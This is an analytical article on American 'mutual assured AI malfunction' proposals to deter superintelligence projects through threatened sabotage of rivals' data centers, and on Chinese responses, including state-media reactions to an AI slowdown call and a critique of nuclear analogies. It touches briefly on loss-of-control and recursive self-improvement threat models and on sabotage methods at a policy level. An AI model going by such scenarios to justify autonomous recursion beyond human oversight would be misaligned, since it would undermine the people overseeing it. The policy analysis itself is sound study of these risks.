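# Chinese Responses to Western Proposals for Deterring or Sabotaging Rival Superintelligence Projects

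## The Western proposals: deterring superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest American AI companies plan for it, and since 2025 some American writers on national security have asked what rival governments would do if one state came close. The best-known answer is that they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

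MAIM includes a forecast of what Beijing will do if the United States pulls ahead, and a set of rules that both governments would have to follow for the outcome to be peaceful. Chinese officials, scholars and military writers can accept the forecast and still reject the rules. Few of them have discussed MAIM by name, and some of their most relevant remarks respond to related American arguments, so it matters which part of the American case a Chinese text addresses.

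### Terms from nuclear strategy

MAIM borrows its name and much of its language from the Cold War. Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an action by shaping what it expects to happen afterwards. The standard example is the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each government knew that a nuclear attack on the other would bring one in return. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It rested on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side could badly hurt the other and neither could prevent it.

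Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Missile-carrying submarines contribute to it because an attacker cannot expect to find and sink them all. A government with such submarines can wait out a false alarm without losing its ability to retaliate.

Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build up weapons in response to a rival. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served this purpose by limiting American and Soviet missile defenses, since a side that trusts its missiles to get through has less reason to build more. Strategic stability usually means crisis stability and arms-race stability together, though some Chinese scholars use the phrase for the whole relationship between two powers.

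Nuclear strategists also thought about threats that nobody would carry out deliberately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match, but either can act in ways that make an accident more likely. Kluth applies this image to the present AI race in his Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. He thinks the race is more like a game of chicken than like the settled deterrence of the later Cold War.

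### The argument step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence matters more than any one weapon because it could speed up all later military invention. They describe two levels of advantage it could give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, for instance by wrecking a country's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize their nuclear weapons, by tracking submarines through a "transparent ocean", locating every mobile launcher, or building a missile defense that works. Other writers call a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. These weapons are conjectural, and Hendrycks and colleagues present them as possibilities.

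In these proposals, rival governments have two outcomes to fear. The leading state could build superintelligence and keep control of it, leaving its rivals' survival dependent on its choices, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. These outcomes are opposites for the leader, but both give its rivals a motive to stop the project. A rival government therefore has to believe that at least one of them could happen, but it does not have to decide which is more likely.

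*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that either outcome would come through an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous research in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. The idea is important to the argument because it explains how a small lead could become a decisive one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, early critics, had pointed out that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart and doubted that either country could gain such an advantage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's center, replied that a country that automated its research first could leap ahead in a short time. They add that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies planning for recursion are wrong.

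Promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. A government in that position would look for ways to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes methods ranging from covert operations that spoil a model's training, to open cyberattacks on data centers, to physical strikes on the buildings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the proposal presents physical attack as a last resort.

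States have sabotaged technologies they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats the threat of sabotage as one of several possible regimes for AI, lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these cases involved two powers that could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, which is the situation between Washington and Beijing.

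The last step of the argument is that the threat of sabotage would lead states to restrain themselves. If every government knows that a dash for superintelligence will provoke attacks on the project, none has a reason to attempt one, and no attack need take place. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the popular version of the argument, applies this reasoning to both America and its rivals. America might threaten cyberattacks on data centers to keep China from its goal, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American project.

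### What the threat consists of

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAIM resembles MAD less closely than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it yields anything, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They argue that MAIM therefore does not depend on a state's ability to strike back after being hit, or on anyone's ability to prove who carried out an act of sabotage. A developer who expects its training runs to fail has reason to hesitate whether or not it can identify the saboteur. A separate section covers Chinese arguments against treating AI like a nuclear weapon.

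This difference opens the proposal to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. If a state that races loses its project, and complying also means giving the project up, then a state loses little by racing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, made much the same point.

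Some simple arithmetic, which neither side uses, shows how much turns on this. Let *V* be the value of winning, *C* the cost of the project, *p* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* any further harm that the racing state suffers when its rivals act. Counting restraint as zero, racing pays when

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *C* + *p* × *L*

Suppose that the prize is worth *V* = 1,000 and the project costs *C* = 50. If sabotage does the racer no harm beyond the loss of the project (*L* = 0), racing is worthwhile until the chance of successful sabotage, *p*, reaches 95 percent. If the rivals' response also does harm worth 1,000, a *p* of 47.5 percent is enough to deter. MAD relied on an enormous *L*, while MAIM in its mild form relies almost entirely on *p*, which would have to be very high because the prize is supposed to be so large. A state can make up for a doubtful *p* by threatening graver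 harm, but that begins to look like a threat of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project takes money and time that the state could have spent on research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, might push it toward safer ones. A state that continued despite repeated warnings would also have shown its intentions, so others could justify stronger measures. These are reasonable arguments that MAIM would slow a racing state, but they give weaker support to the claim that no power would dare to race.

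### The conditions

Each government must be able to see what its rival is doing for restraint to follow. An intelligence recursion would take place inside a company's or a government's computers and might look from outside like ordinary data center use. Hendrycks and Khoja count on intelligence agencies, which already routinely spy on foreign AI work, and eventually on agreed inspections. Critics regard observability as the weak point, as the title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* indicates.

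Each government must also be able to disable the project. The evidence is firmest here because it concerns the physical state of the industry. Frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Defending all this would take time and slow the defender down. These are claims about 2025, however, and defenses can improve. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects came to resist covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

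*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that stability requires each side to be able to see and disable the other's projects. If Washington could cripple Chinese projects while its own were safe, the arrangement would not meet the definition of MAIM, and China would presumably consider it unfair.

Rivals must also believe the threat. Several critics objected that there is no clear line that would trigger sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is such a line, and that deterrence can work without sharp ones. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that nobody has tested the threshold. The analogy only partly supports them, because everyone notices an attack on a power grid, whereas progress toward superintelligence may consist of many steps with no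 obvious last one before the danger point.

Finally, there must be time to act. Abecassis suggested that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning lines if recursion proved too late a trigger. All these conditions depend on what governments perceive. Hendrycks and Khoja largely assume this perception in China's case, writing that Chinese analysts must be as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones.

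### The proposed safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think that threats alone would keep the peace. They call MAIM a potentially stable regime that could require care to maintain, and they propose measures to support crisis stability. Governments would explain to each other their escalation ladders, the order in which they would move from mild responses to severe ones, so that a state would be less likely to mistake a limited cyber operation for the start of a war. Developers would build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people and create less pressure for revenge. Governments would also allow some transparency into data centers, which would reduce the risk of an attack on a harmless project.

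To address the arms race, Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend talks among several states to define and update red lines, and verification through measures such as location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. This last recommendation is the least intuitive, since it would leave a government's most valuable technology exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind the precedent of the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles because a shield for one would have alarmed the other.

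The parallel is limited because MAIM relies on continual espionage and on cyberattacks prepared in advance. The treaty restricted defenses that both parties could count from satellites, and it did not require either of them to break into the other's systems. Hendrycks and colleagues include a table that separates manageable technical tasks from harder political ones. It lists preparing cyberattacks against AI data centers as manageable, and defining thresholds and signaling intent as harder. A government could easily prepare the attacks without ever defining its thresholds or signaling its intent.

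*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained AI system) from terrorists and small "rogue" states, through measures such as export controls and chip tracking. Competitiveness means building chips at home, reducing dependence on Taiwan, and adopting AI in the armed forces. The paper argues that the Western world should stay at the forefront. The mutual restraint it offers China therefore covers bids for monopoly but not ordinary rivalry.

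### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage a dangerous project, so MAIM is the default whether or not anyone chooses it. It also recommends that governments maintain this situation and make it safer through the measures just described.

The paper makes its descriptive claim about MAIM with varying confidence. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" of the AI powers, the summary that the world is approaching such a dynamic, and the introduction that it could emerge. The central verb also changes between versions. The April 2025 summary says that states "may threaten to sabotage" destabilizing projects, while the version that circulated as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states "may preventively sabotage" them. Because sabotage happens only after deterrence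 has failed, a Chinese reader could come away from these two texts with different ideas of what the Americans had in mind.

The evidence for the description is weaker than the word "already" implies. It consists of a motive, inferred from how states behave, and a vulnerability, observed in today's data centers. It includes no government announcement of such a policy, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change, as happened with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

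This distinction also shapes how Hendrycks and Khoja defend their proposals. When critics warn of strikes launched on poor intelligence, the two answer that the race for superintelligence itself creates this danger and that their proposals reduce it. That is fair, but it depends on governments adopting the escalation ladders, talks and inspections along with the threats. Without them, the result is the "unstructured preemption" that Hendrycks and Khoja want to avoid. A Chinese strategist could also accept their description but not their recommendation. Such a strategist would prepare for American sabotage and would not expect it to bring stability.

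### How MAIM differs from preventive war

Preventive war is an attack on a rival because it is growing stronger, before it has done anything else that would justify war. Some people advocated this in the nuclear age, and Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell contemplated drastic measures against a rising Soviet Union. MAIM differs from preventive war in that it targets a particular kind of project rather than the state that runs it. It is also conditional, because a government that gives up its bid for dominance has, in principle, nothing to fear. In their list of frequently asked questions, Hendrycks and colleagues answer "No" to whether they advocate attacks. They also oppose an American bid for monopoly, which they argue would provoke the hostility it was supposed to overcome.

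Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that preventive war might follow if MAIM failed. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Still, the line between sabotage and war is thin. Under MAIM, a rival may treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defense. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A government whose data center was set on fire would regard that as an attack on its territory, whatever the theory behind it.

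### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr proposes removing the threat of attack altogether. He doubts that MAIM is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks it reverses the logic of the Cold War, when, on his reading, peace held because neither side could profit from a first strike and each could be sure of retaliating. A standing threat to strike first at the rival's AI projects would recreate the danger that secure retaliation had removed.

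His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would invest heavily in intelligence on foreign AI programs and on accidents and misuse. It would continue its own AI development to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing, concealing, and defending its AI infrastructure, adding spare capacity, and preparing society to keep functioning during disruption.

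Mazarr and Hendrycks give opposite advice on hardening, which means making computing sites harder to disable. Mazarr argues that a well-protected data center calms a crisis because its owner need not fear a sudden attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that heavy protection makes a race more likely to cause panic, because rivals lose the power to stop it. The evidence cannot settle this in general, since the answer depends on how fast superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with years between a discovery and its military use, so nobody would gain much from a surprise attack. But if recursive self-improvement could produce dominance within months, hardening would protect the project that rivals had most reason to fear. Mazarr admits that perceptions count as much as reality, and that a single dramatic threshold would change his conclusions.

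The promise of restraint is the other weak point. Mazarr says there is too little trust between the two countries for promises to be enough on their own. A state that was certain to gain overwhelming power would find it hard to commit to restraint in advance, though a pledge might be more credible while both sides are still unsure who will gain what. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also takes the Cold War as a model and proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out an attack.

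### The proposal in 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay appears to be their latest full restatement of MAIM. Scholarly debate still centers on the 2025 texts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, cites the original proposal alongside criticisms by Abecassis, by Wildeford and Delaney, and by RAND researchers who studied the risks of preventive attack. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* extends the idea by sketching a "Multi-Sovereign MAIM", in which deterrent capabilities are held by every participating nation and by an international organization that controls computing resources.

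American policy discussion has also taken up a different kind of deterrence. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, calls for a national AI deterrence strategy and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. The strategy would protect American AI from theft, sabotage and coercion by committing the government to specific responses, such as sanctions, under rules that are detailed internally but stated more vaguely in public. Washington would therefore threaten to punish the kind of sabotage that MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable to.

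## Direct replies, and the official view that American AI alarm serves containment

A short search of the Chinese-language web found no Chinese text that mentions MAIM or responds to it. The search used the paper's title, 超级智能战略, and two likely translations of "mutual assured AI malfunction", 相互确保人工智能失灵 and 相互确保人工智能故障, modeled on the Chinese term for mutual assured destruction, and returned only Western pages. It did not cover Chinese journal databases or Chinese commentary on Eric Schmidt's other remarks about AI and data centers, so a direct reply may exist.

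More than eighteen months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper, a Chinese reply is hard to find, if one exists. This apparent silence is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks, because it could reflect close attention as easily as indifference. Washington has not announced MAIM as its policy, so the foreign ministry has had no official policy to protest. An official who publicly discussed sabotaging AI projects would invite questions about China's own preparations, and any serious discussion may take place in reports that never leave the government.

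### The nearest Chinese texts

Some Chinese scholars have written about American technology policy in the language of war. In early 2025, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, and her student Wang Biye published *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (roughly, "America's strategy of turning technology competition with China into warfare"). They argue that Washington fears losing its dominance and has extended four traditional strategies of war to technology: attrition, denial, punishment and risk (Cai and Wang, 2025). They list export controls, investment reviews, market exclusion, limits on scientific exchange, and technology alliances as the instruments. The article does not list sabotage, and it came out at about the same time as the MAIM paper, so it is very unlikely to be a reply.

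It still helps in guessing how a Chinese reader would classify MAIM. In deterrence theory, a state threatens denial when it warns a rival that its attempt will fail, and punishment when it warns that the rival will suffer afterwards. MAIM in its mild form is a threat of denial. A reader who already regards chip controls as a wartime strategy of denial could easily see sabotage as a more violent version of the same policy, though Cai and Wang do not make that connection themselves.

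In October 2025, seven months after the American paper, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University published *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of US-China AI rivalry under Trump 2.0"). Lu and Cai (2025) describe an American policy built around national security, with less attention to ethics and more systematic sanctions. They recommend joint research on AI risks and, in security matters, a focus on crisis management. This advice is close to the talks and escalation ladders that Hendrycks and colleagues want, but Lu and Cai do not base it on a theory of mutual threats, and their abstract mentions neither MAIM nor sabotage.

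The fear that drives MAIM is familiar to Chinese writers. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, describes Americans pursuing "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass human beings, while worrying that China will reach it first. Di thinks the American AI boom is a bubble. He recommends winning over other countries with cheap, open Chinese models, which requires no action against American projects.

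The Chinese state press has responded to one accusation of interference with American data centers. In the spring and summer of 2026, some Americans suggested that Beijing was behind local opposition to new sites. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) traced the theory in May. In August, China Daily's editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) dismissed it as baseless and recalled that Fox News had apologized on air after a guest, the investor Kevin O'Leary, alleged that Chinese money was funding protest groups in Utah. The accusation concerned propaganda and money, not cyberattacks. But if Beijing's public position is that it is a smear to accuse it of even supporting local protests, Chinese officials would find it awkward to say openly that they might disable the same data centers.

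### The reaction of September 2026

Chinese state media and the foreign ministry have replied at length to a different American proposal. In an essay on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the call to slow down. The Chinese replies therefore address a request for slower development combined with tighter controls on China, not a threat of sabotage.

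Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, responded the next day. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script") reposts its Chinese text. Global Times concedes that rapid progress in AI has brought risks of losing control, and calls them a problem for all humanity. But it says Amodei's essay hides a plan to "choke" China first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. As evidence it lists the ban on chips and equipment, action against "distillation" (training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one), and better protection of model weights against theft. It concludes that Washington wants to keep a monopoly on frontier technology and exclude China from global AI governance.

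On September 14, China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, published an editorial calling the three executives' agreement "a coordinated play" meant to blunt China's advance, obtain favorable policies at home, and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. The editorial, quoted at greatest length in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, compared the arrangement to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing its guest list. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* also cites the editorial's claim that the Americans were turning to restrictions on software because controls on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

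Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun commented at a routine briefing the same day. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He also said all parties should promote open and inclusive development.

### The argument at its strongest

Chinese critics can make their case without denying that AI is dangerous. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese standards body released a safety framework on the day of the China Daily editorial. The framework, drafted under the guidance of the internet regulator, warned of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the danger that Amodei gave as his reason for caution. Global Times also concedes the danger, but objects to who would bear the burden of reducing it.

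If the danger is common to all, a remedy has to include China, which has the strongest AI industry after America's. Amodei agrees that pacing AI globally will require cooperation with China, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The article also quotes his hope that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator interviewed by the newspaper, called these positions contradictory. A government that agreed to fall further behind before negotiating would negotiate from a weaker position than it holds now, and would have to trust a rival that had just said it wanted a bigger lead.

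Global Times also argues that because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, excluding it would raise the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control. The argument has some merit, since Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and an agreement among three American companies would not cover them. In March, China Daily's *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026) had already observed that developers in Silicon Valley were building products on Chinese models.

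The charge of containment is well supported where it rests on Amodei's own words about China, but it is weaker as an account of motive. Companies may well hope to profit from a slowdown, but that does not show that the danger is imaginary, and the Chinese standards body evidently does not think it is. Protecting model weights from theft also seems out of place on the Global Times list, since China could not claim a right to those weights and any safety regime Beijing might join would presumably require the same protection.

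### How much weight each kind of source carries

Guo speaks for the Chinese government, so his remarks are the most authoritative of these three replies, but they are also the vaguest. He proposed no countermeasure, and the accusation of containment is in the wording of CNA and The Straits Times, not in the remarks they quote. The commerce ministry also commented on Amodei's essay, according to Stan. A ministry statement is good evidence of the position Beijing is prepared to defend in public, but little evidence of what its security services are planning.

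Documents with practical consequences can be more informative than a spokesman's answer. The safety framework shows which risks regulators want Chinese developers to watch. A minister's signed article is a strong sign of priorities. Vesti.bg's Bulgarian report *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* describes one in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put regime security first among six AI risks.

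A China Daily editorial mainly shows what the authorities want foreigners to hear, and that message can change quickly. On September 23, the day before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the newspaper ran a much milder opinion piece, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), which describes the American executives' agreement as a rare display of unity and presents the question as how to develop and govern AI effectively. The summit may explain the change of tone, though one opinion piece is not enough to show this.

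It is harder to tell how far Global Times speaks for the government. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) points out that it belongs to People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party, and that its argument matches Beijing's response to foreign criticism of its military spending, which is that China's growth threatens nobody and Washington wants to hold it back. It is also known for harsher language than diplomats use. Foreign outlets called its September 13 piece an editorial, but the Chinese text that Beijing Daily reposted does not carry the label 社评, which Global Times puts on its formal editorials. It is safer to treat the piece as a commentary that the authorities were happy to see published. The experts quoted in the newspaper's news reports deserve even less weight, because its reporters choose whom to quote.

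A scholar's article does not necessarily reflect the government's views. The state broadcaster CGTN published *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) with a note that the views were the author's and not necessarily its own. Xiao Qian is a vice dean at a Tsinghua University institute on AI governance. People in such posts may well talk to officials, but an article does not prove that any official agrees with it. State funding does not prove this either. The National Social Science Fund's support for Cai and Wang's article on technology warfare shows only that the state thinks the subject worth studying.

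Cai Cuihong's work shows how widely one scholar's published views can vary. She has written about American "warfare" in technology. In August 2026 she gave an interview to Guancha, a nationalist website. The introduction to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes American alarm about Chinese models as close to panic and places it in a campaign that began under the first Trump administration. But Cai's China Daily article, *Shared safety responsibility*, calls for China and the United States to build practical guardrails together. It would be misleading to quote any one of these as the Chinese view, or to assume that the friendly article is for show and the hostile one is sincere.

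The charge that American talk of AI danger is really about China predates September. In July, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026). The article replied to a Republican committee chairman who had called China the "supervillain" of AI, and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that China overtaking America was a bigger risk than safety or job losses. Similar arguments appeared in several state outlets over several months, so the September reaction was probably a settled line rather than an outburst. They are not independent judgments, however, because one party supervises all these newspapers.

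### The American reply

Amodei's defenders can answer that a slowdown would bind American companies first. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) itself quotes him as saying that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece on a progressive American site, stresses that he offered independent auditors permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems and asked competitors to do the same. A company that only wanted to hurt Chinese rivals would have no reason to accept this. Amodei also worried that China might gain from his proposal. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China chose not to slow down.

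A second answer is that the people in Washington who talk most about beating China have generally opposed a slowdown. Capelouto describes China as a bogeyman that Americans invoke against slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's idea the day after the essay appeared, saying that America was leading China and should stay ahead. His rejection suggests that the call for a slowdown is not Washington's containment policy.

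In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times report, Qi (2026) presents a Chinese reply in which experts say that both American camps want to contain China and keep American technological hegemony, and disagree only about the method. The report cites Bessent and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, both of whom opposed falling behind China. This theory explains the disagreement in Washington, but if Americans contain China by slowing down and also by refusing to slow down, it is hard to think of an American AI policy that would count against it.

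Still, the American reply does not fully answer the complaint, because American companies could make a real sacrifice while widening their lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that American capabilities grow by 10 units a year and Chinese capabilities by 9, so the lead grows by 1. If American companies voluntarily slow to 7 while chip controls and a ban on distillation hold Chinese companies to 4, the Americans give up almost a third of their progress, but their lead grows by 3 units a year. That would support both Amodei's point that his industry had accepted a burden and Global Times's complaint that China had fallen further behind.

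The two parts of the proposal also differ in who would enforce them. The restraint on American companies was a promise by executives, which the president had dismissed, while controls on chip sales were already American policy. A Chinese official could reasonably expect the chip controls, which hurt China, to outlast the restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI, which would lapse under competitive pressure. Global Times made a version of this point in its September 18 investigation, saying that the same companies were adding computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. An enforceable American limit, or an offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, would answer this objection much better than the executives' good faith.

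### Applying the argument to sabotage

What follows is inference, because none of the September texts discusses sabotage of AI projects. The officials and editors behind them might say something different if asked.

If Chinese editors regard a voluntary American slowdown as containment because chip controls accompany it, they would very probably say the same of a threat to disable Chinese data centers. Sabotage would stop a project that chip controls only make slower and more expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends export controls alongside deterrence, which would strengthen this reading because the combination resembles the one the Global Times piece criticized. China Daily's image of a club would apply as well, because American strategists would be setting rules for China without consulting it if they decided which Chinese projects were dangerous enough to attack.

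Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer the last point by proposing talks on red lines. An agreed threshold would meet the objection about the club, but to reach one, the two governments would have to discuss openly which of each other's projects they might attack. Chinese editors have so far asked for something more modest. The September 14 editorial ended by recommending cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and pointed to the two governments' planned talks on AI safety.

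MAIM might also appeal more to a Chinese strategist than Amodei's proposal because its threat runs in both directions, whereas under his plan only the United States would restrict the other side. MAIM's target is the kind of monopoly that Global Times accuses Washington of seeking. Someone who believes that accusation has good reason to reject American threats against Chinese projects, and equally good reason to want the means to stop an American one. State media have publicly argued the first point in their complaints about chips and models. The argument for being able to stop an American project would have to come from people who plan for conflict, and they have less reason to publish.

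## The argument that AI cannot be managed like nuclear weapons

Chinese scholars write openly about whether the history of nuclear weapons is a useful guide to AI. MAIM takes its name and much of its appeal from the belief that it is. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), both of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject that belief in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the nuclear analogy trap"), which may be the fullest Chinese argument against the comparison. The paper appeared in issue 3 of the Journal of International Studies (国际政治研究), a peer-reviewed Peking University journal.

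Su and Jia do not mention MAIM, although they cite a commentary of April 25, 2025, in a footnote, several weeks after the American paper came out. They argue against people who want to control AI the way governments control nuclear technology. They name Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, who wants to restrict the release of frontier models. They also name Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who saw nuclear arms control as a model for stopping an AI arms race, and the UN secretary-general António Guterres, who called for an AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. (Su and Jia say that Guterres took up Kissinger and Allison's idea, but he spoke in July 2023 and the essay they cite dates from that October.) All of them were asking for restraint, and none proposed attacking data centers, so Su and Jia's view of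 MAIM can only be inferred.

### Three differences

Su and Jia first explain why comparing AI to nuclear weapons is appealing. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could cause a catastrophe, and both advanced quickly while two great powers were rivals. They also trace the comparison to an international relations theory that a state rises by mastering the "leading sector" of its time, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles and Germany with chemicals. They then cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who instead gives more weight to how widely a technology spreads through an economy. Electrification, for example, took about fifty years to raise productivity. If spread matters that much, AI and nuclear technology are very different, and Su and Jia list the differences in a three-row table.

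The top row concerns how the technology is made and how it spreads. Nuclear technology was developed mostly in secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited range of uses. AI developers depend on open-source code and open exchange, and much of AI's value comes from uses that nobody specified in advance. Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power than nuclear power. They draw on the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who argued that nuclear power needs a central authority to control it, while solar power suits loose, self-organized management.

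Su and Jia describe nuclear risk as "information asymmetry", meaning that a regulator knows what the danger is but not where it is. Inspectors know to look for missing plutonium, for example. Su and Jia describe AI risk as "common ignorance" because no one can say beforehand what the dangers will be or where they will appear. This difference also affects relations between great powers. The nuclear powers knew what they were competing over and what the limits were, so they could compete and still cooperate to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Rivals in AI compete in many fields at once and share no "bottom line" of risk.

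The last row is about governance. Nuclear technology suits a strict, centralized system whose main purpose is to prevent proliferation. AI is instead governed by a "regime complex", meaning overlapping rules and institutions with nobody in overall charge. The European Union, the United States, Britain and China are trying different methods, including risk tiers, audits and "sandboxes" (supervised trials of new products). Su and Jia see little reason to expect these methods to converge.

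### Two errors

Su and Jia think comparing AI with nuclear technology leads people into two errors. In one, which they call the "disruptive technology" error, people liken the two because each stood out from the other technologies of its day. This shows only that both are exceptional. A school's best swimmer and best chess player are both exceptional too, but the same coach would not necessarily suit them. The comparison exaggerates both AI's difference from today's other technologies and its similarity to nuclear weapons.

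Su and Jia also warn that a government convinced that AI is this century's atomic bomb may underfund everything else. Hardly anyone before 2022 expected AI to be so important, and they quote a contributor to a 2020 volume who doubted that AI weapons could affect the global balance of power as nuclear weapons had. Nobody can predict the next disruptive technology either, and a country that puts all its money into AI might miss it.

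The "Cold War" error is to treat the United States and China like the United States and the Soviet Union. Su and Jia describe the Soviet-American contest as close to zero-sum, between two blocs that hardly traded with each other. China and the United States depend on each other economically, and other countries also have significant power. Framing their relationship as a contest that one of them must "win" makes every disagreement over standards or markets look decisive, and could push them into the arms race it describes.

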